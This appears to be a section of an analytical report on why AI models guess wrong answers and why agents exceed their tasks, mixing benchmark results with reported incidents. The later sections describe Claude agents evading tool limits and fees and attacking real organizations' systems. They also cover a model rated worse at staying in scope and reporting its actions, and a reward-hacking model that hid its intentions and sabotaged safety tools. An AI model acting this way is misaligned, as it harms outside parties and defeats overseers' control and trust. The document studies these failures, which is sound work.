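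The table gives results, in percent, from October and November 2026. The rates for the two Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Values marked ≈ are calculated from the firm's other published figures, mainly a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect).

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong answers, of all questions |
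|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | ≈57 | ≈12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | ≈65–79 | 59 | ≈12–20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65 | 50 | ≈17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 11 | ≈5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 4 | ≈2 |

Fable 5.2 seems to guess slightly more readily than Opus 5.5, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it can answer more of the questions correctly. Argon is rarely wrong but leaves about half the questions without a correct answer. The best choice of model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

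Guessing, as counted here, includes repeating a false fact that the model has firmly learned, while a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Each model is also graded on the questions it misses, and those Fable misses are probably harder on average than those Argon misses.

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and its scale differs between developers. "High" was the top setting for Argon, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at "max". The setting can greatly affect how often a model guesses. Carbon's guessing rate was 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high. Longer reasoning may turn up a plausible answer that the model then accepts, or errors may build up along the way.

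The rates also depend on the choice of questions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. Argon's rate was 15 percent on the old version and 4 percent on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's was 51 percent on the old version and 50 percent on the new one.

### Guessing and generation order

Generating text from left to right could encourage guessing. After "The company was founded in", a year is by far the most likely next token, even if the model hasn't learned the right one. But the test calls for only the answer, with no such lead-in, and a model that reasons first can detect its uncertainty before answering. The errors in LeCun's formula also accumulate little over a short answer. With an error rate of 1 percent per token, a three-token answer is fully correct 97 percent of the time.

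If all five models in the table write from left to right, generation order alone cannot explain why one guesses 4 percent of the time and another 59 percent. Whether they all do depends on how the companies built them. The two results for Carbon are firmer evidence because they come from the same model, whose guessing rate almost tripled when only the effort setting changed.

The reward used in post-training is a more promising explanation. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If a grader gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, guessing earns p points on average, so it always pays. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing earns

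p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above k/(1 + k). The threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of one point and 90 percent for a penalty of nine. Training with each of these rewards could produce models with the same knowledge and very different guessing rates.

Jackson and colleagues say benchmarks that reward guessing reinforce overconfidence during post-training. On the original version of the test, the guessing rate fell from 81 percent for GPT-5 in 2025 to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Model size predicts this rate poorly. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models had more knowledge but did not consistently guess less, and on the current version of the test LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8 percent.

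The prompt also does not specify how sure a model must be before it answers, so a model that is 60 percent sure could reasonably answer or decline. Some of the spread may therefore come from models that judge their own knowledge equally well but interpret the prompt differently.

### Agents that went beyond their task

More serious failures of control involve agents, which write commands that other software carries out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have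 stopped. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Four earlier incidents were worse because Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes them partly to how the tests were set up. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

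The false description was only part of the cause. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still attacked them. The models kept to their assigned exercise throughout, and in some cases they tried to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* identifies motivated reasoning by the models, their harmful pursuit of a narrow task, and weaknesses in the company's own operational security.

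The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw similar behaviour in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This kind of failure can therefore occur without a configuration error.

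These figures do not give a general failure rate. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, while the institute's rate was about one run in five. The two counts used different definitions of a failure, and in many of the 141,000 runs the model may never have reached the internet. The search also missed one incident, which Anthropic found only when it gathered more transcripts for METR.

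In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Saachi Jain, who heads safety at the company, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Such scores can show that behaviour changed between two versions, but not what caused the change.

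Complaints continued after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) finds the model poor at working out what users want and very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but one would expect this behavior if the reward had drifted away from what users want.

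An experiment at Anthropic makes the role of the reward more plausible. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 paper on reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers trained an experimental model on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

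### Why observation cannot separate the causes

Several explanations fit an agent that keeps attacking a system it should have left alone:

- The next-token objective may have taught it to imitate accounts of hacking contests, whose authors usually persist until they succeed.
- Reinforcement learning may have rewarded it for finding the protected data and given it nothing for stopping to ask.
- The instructions may have left the limits of the exercise unclear, or described them wrongly.
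- The test's operators may have given it tools and network access that made the harm possible.
- Left-to-right generation may have made another attack a likely continuation of a transcript full of attacks, much as wrong sums led to more wrong sums in the running-sum experiment.

All five explanations can be true at once, and each predicts much the same transcript. Anthropic's edited transcript is more informative than the original incident because the edit changed one factor and kept the model fixed. It shows that the behavior did not require a mistaken belief about the simulation, but it does not separate the effect of the reward from that of generation order, since both stayed the same.

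Comparing released models does not solve this problem, because companies change the training data, model size, reward and tools together. If the models all generate text in the same order, comparing them also cannot show the effect of order. For example, if left-to-right writing adds c percentage points to every model's guessing rate, Carbon's 11 percent and Opus 5.5's 50 percent are compatible with any c from 0 to 11, and the gap between them is always 39 points. The effects may also interact. A reward for guessing might raise the rate only in a model that has to commit to its first words, in which case removing either the reward or the need to commit would lower the rate.

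Developers can vary some of these factors separately. They can train copies of one model with different penalties for wrong answers, or rerun an agent's task with clearer instructions or fewer permissions. To vary generation order, they need a model such as DiffusionGemma, which can generate text both ways with the same weights. They could then measure how much generation order contributes to guessing in that model by asking it the same factual questions in each mode, with the same prompt and a similar amount of reasoning.
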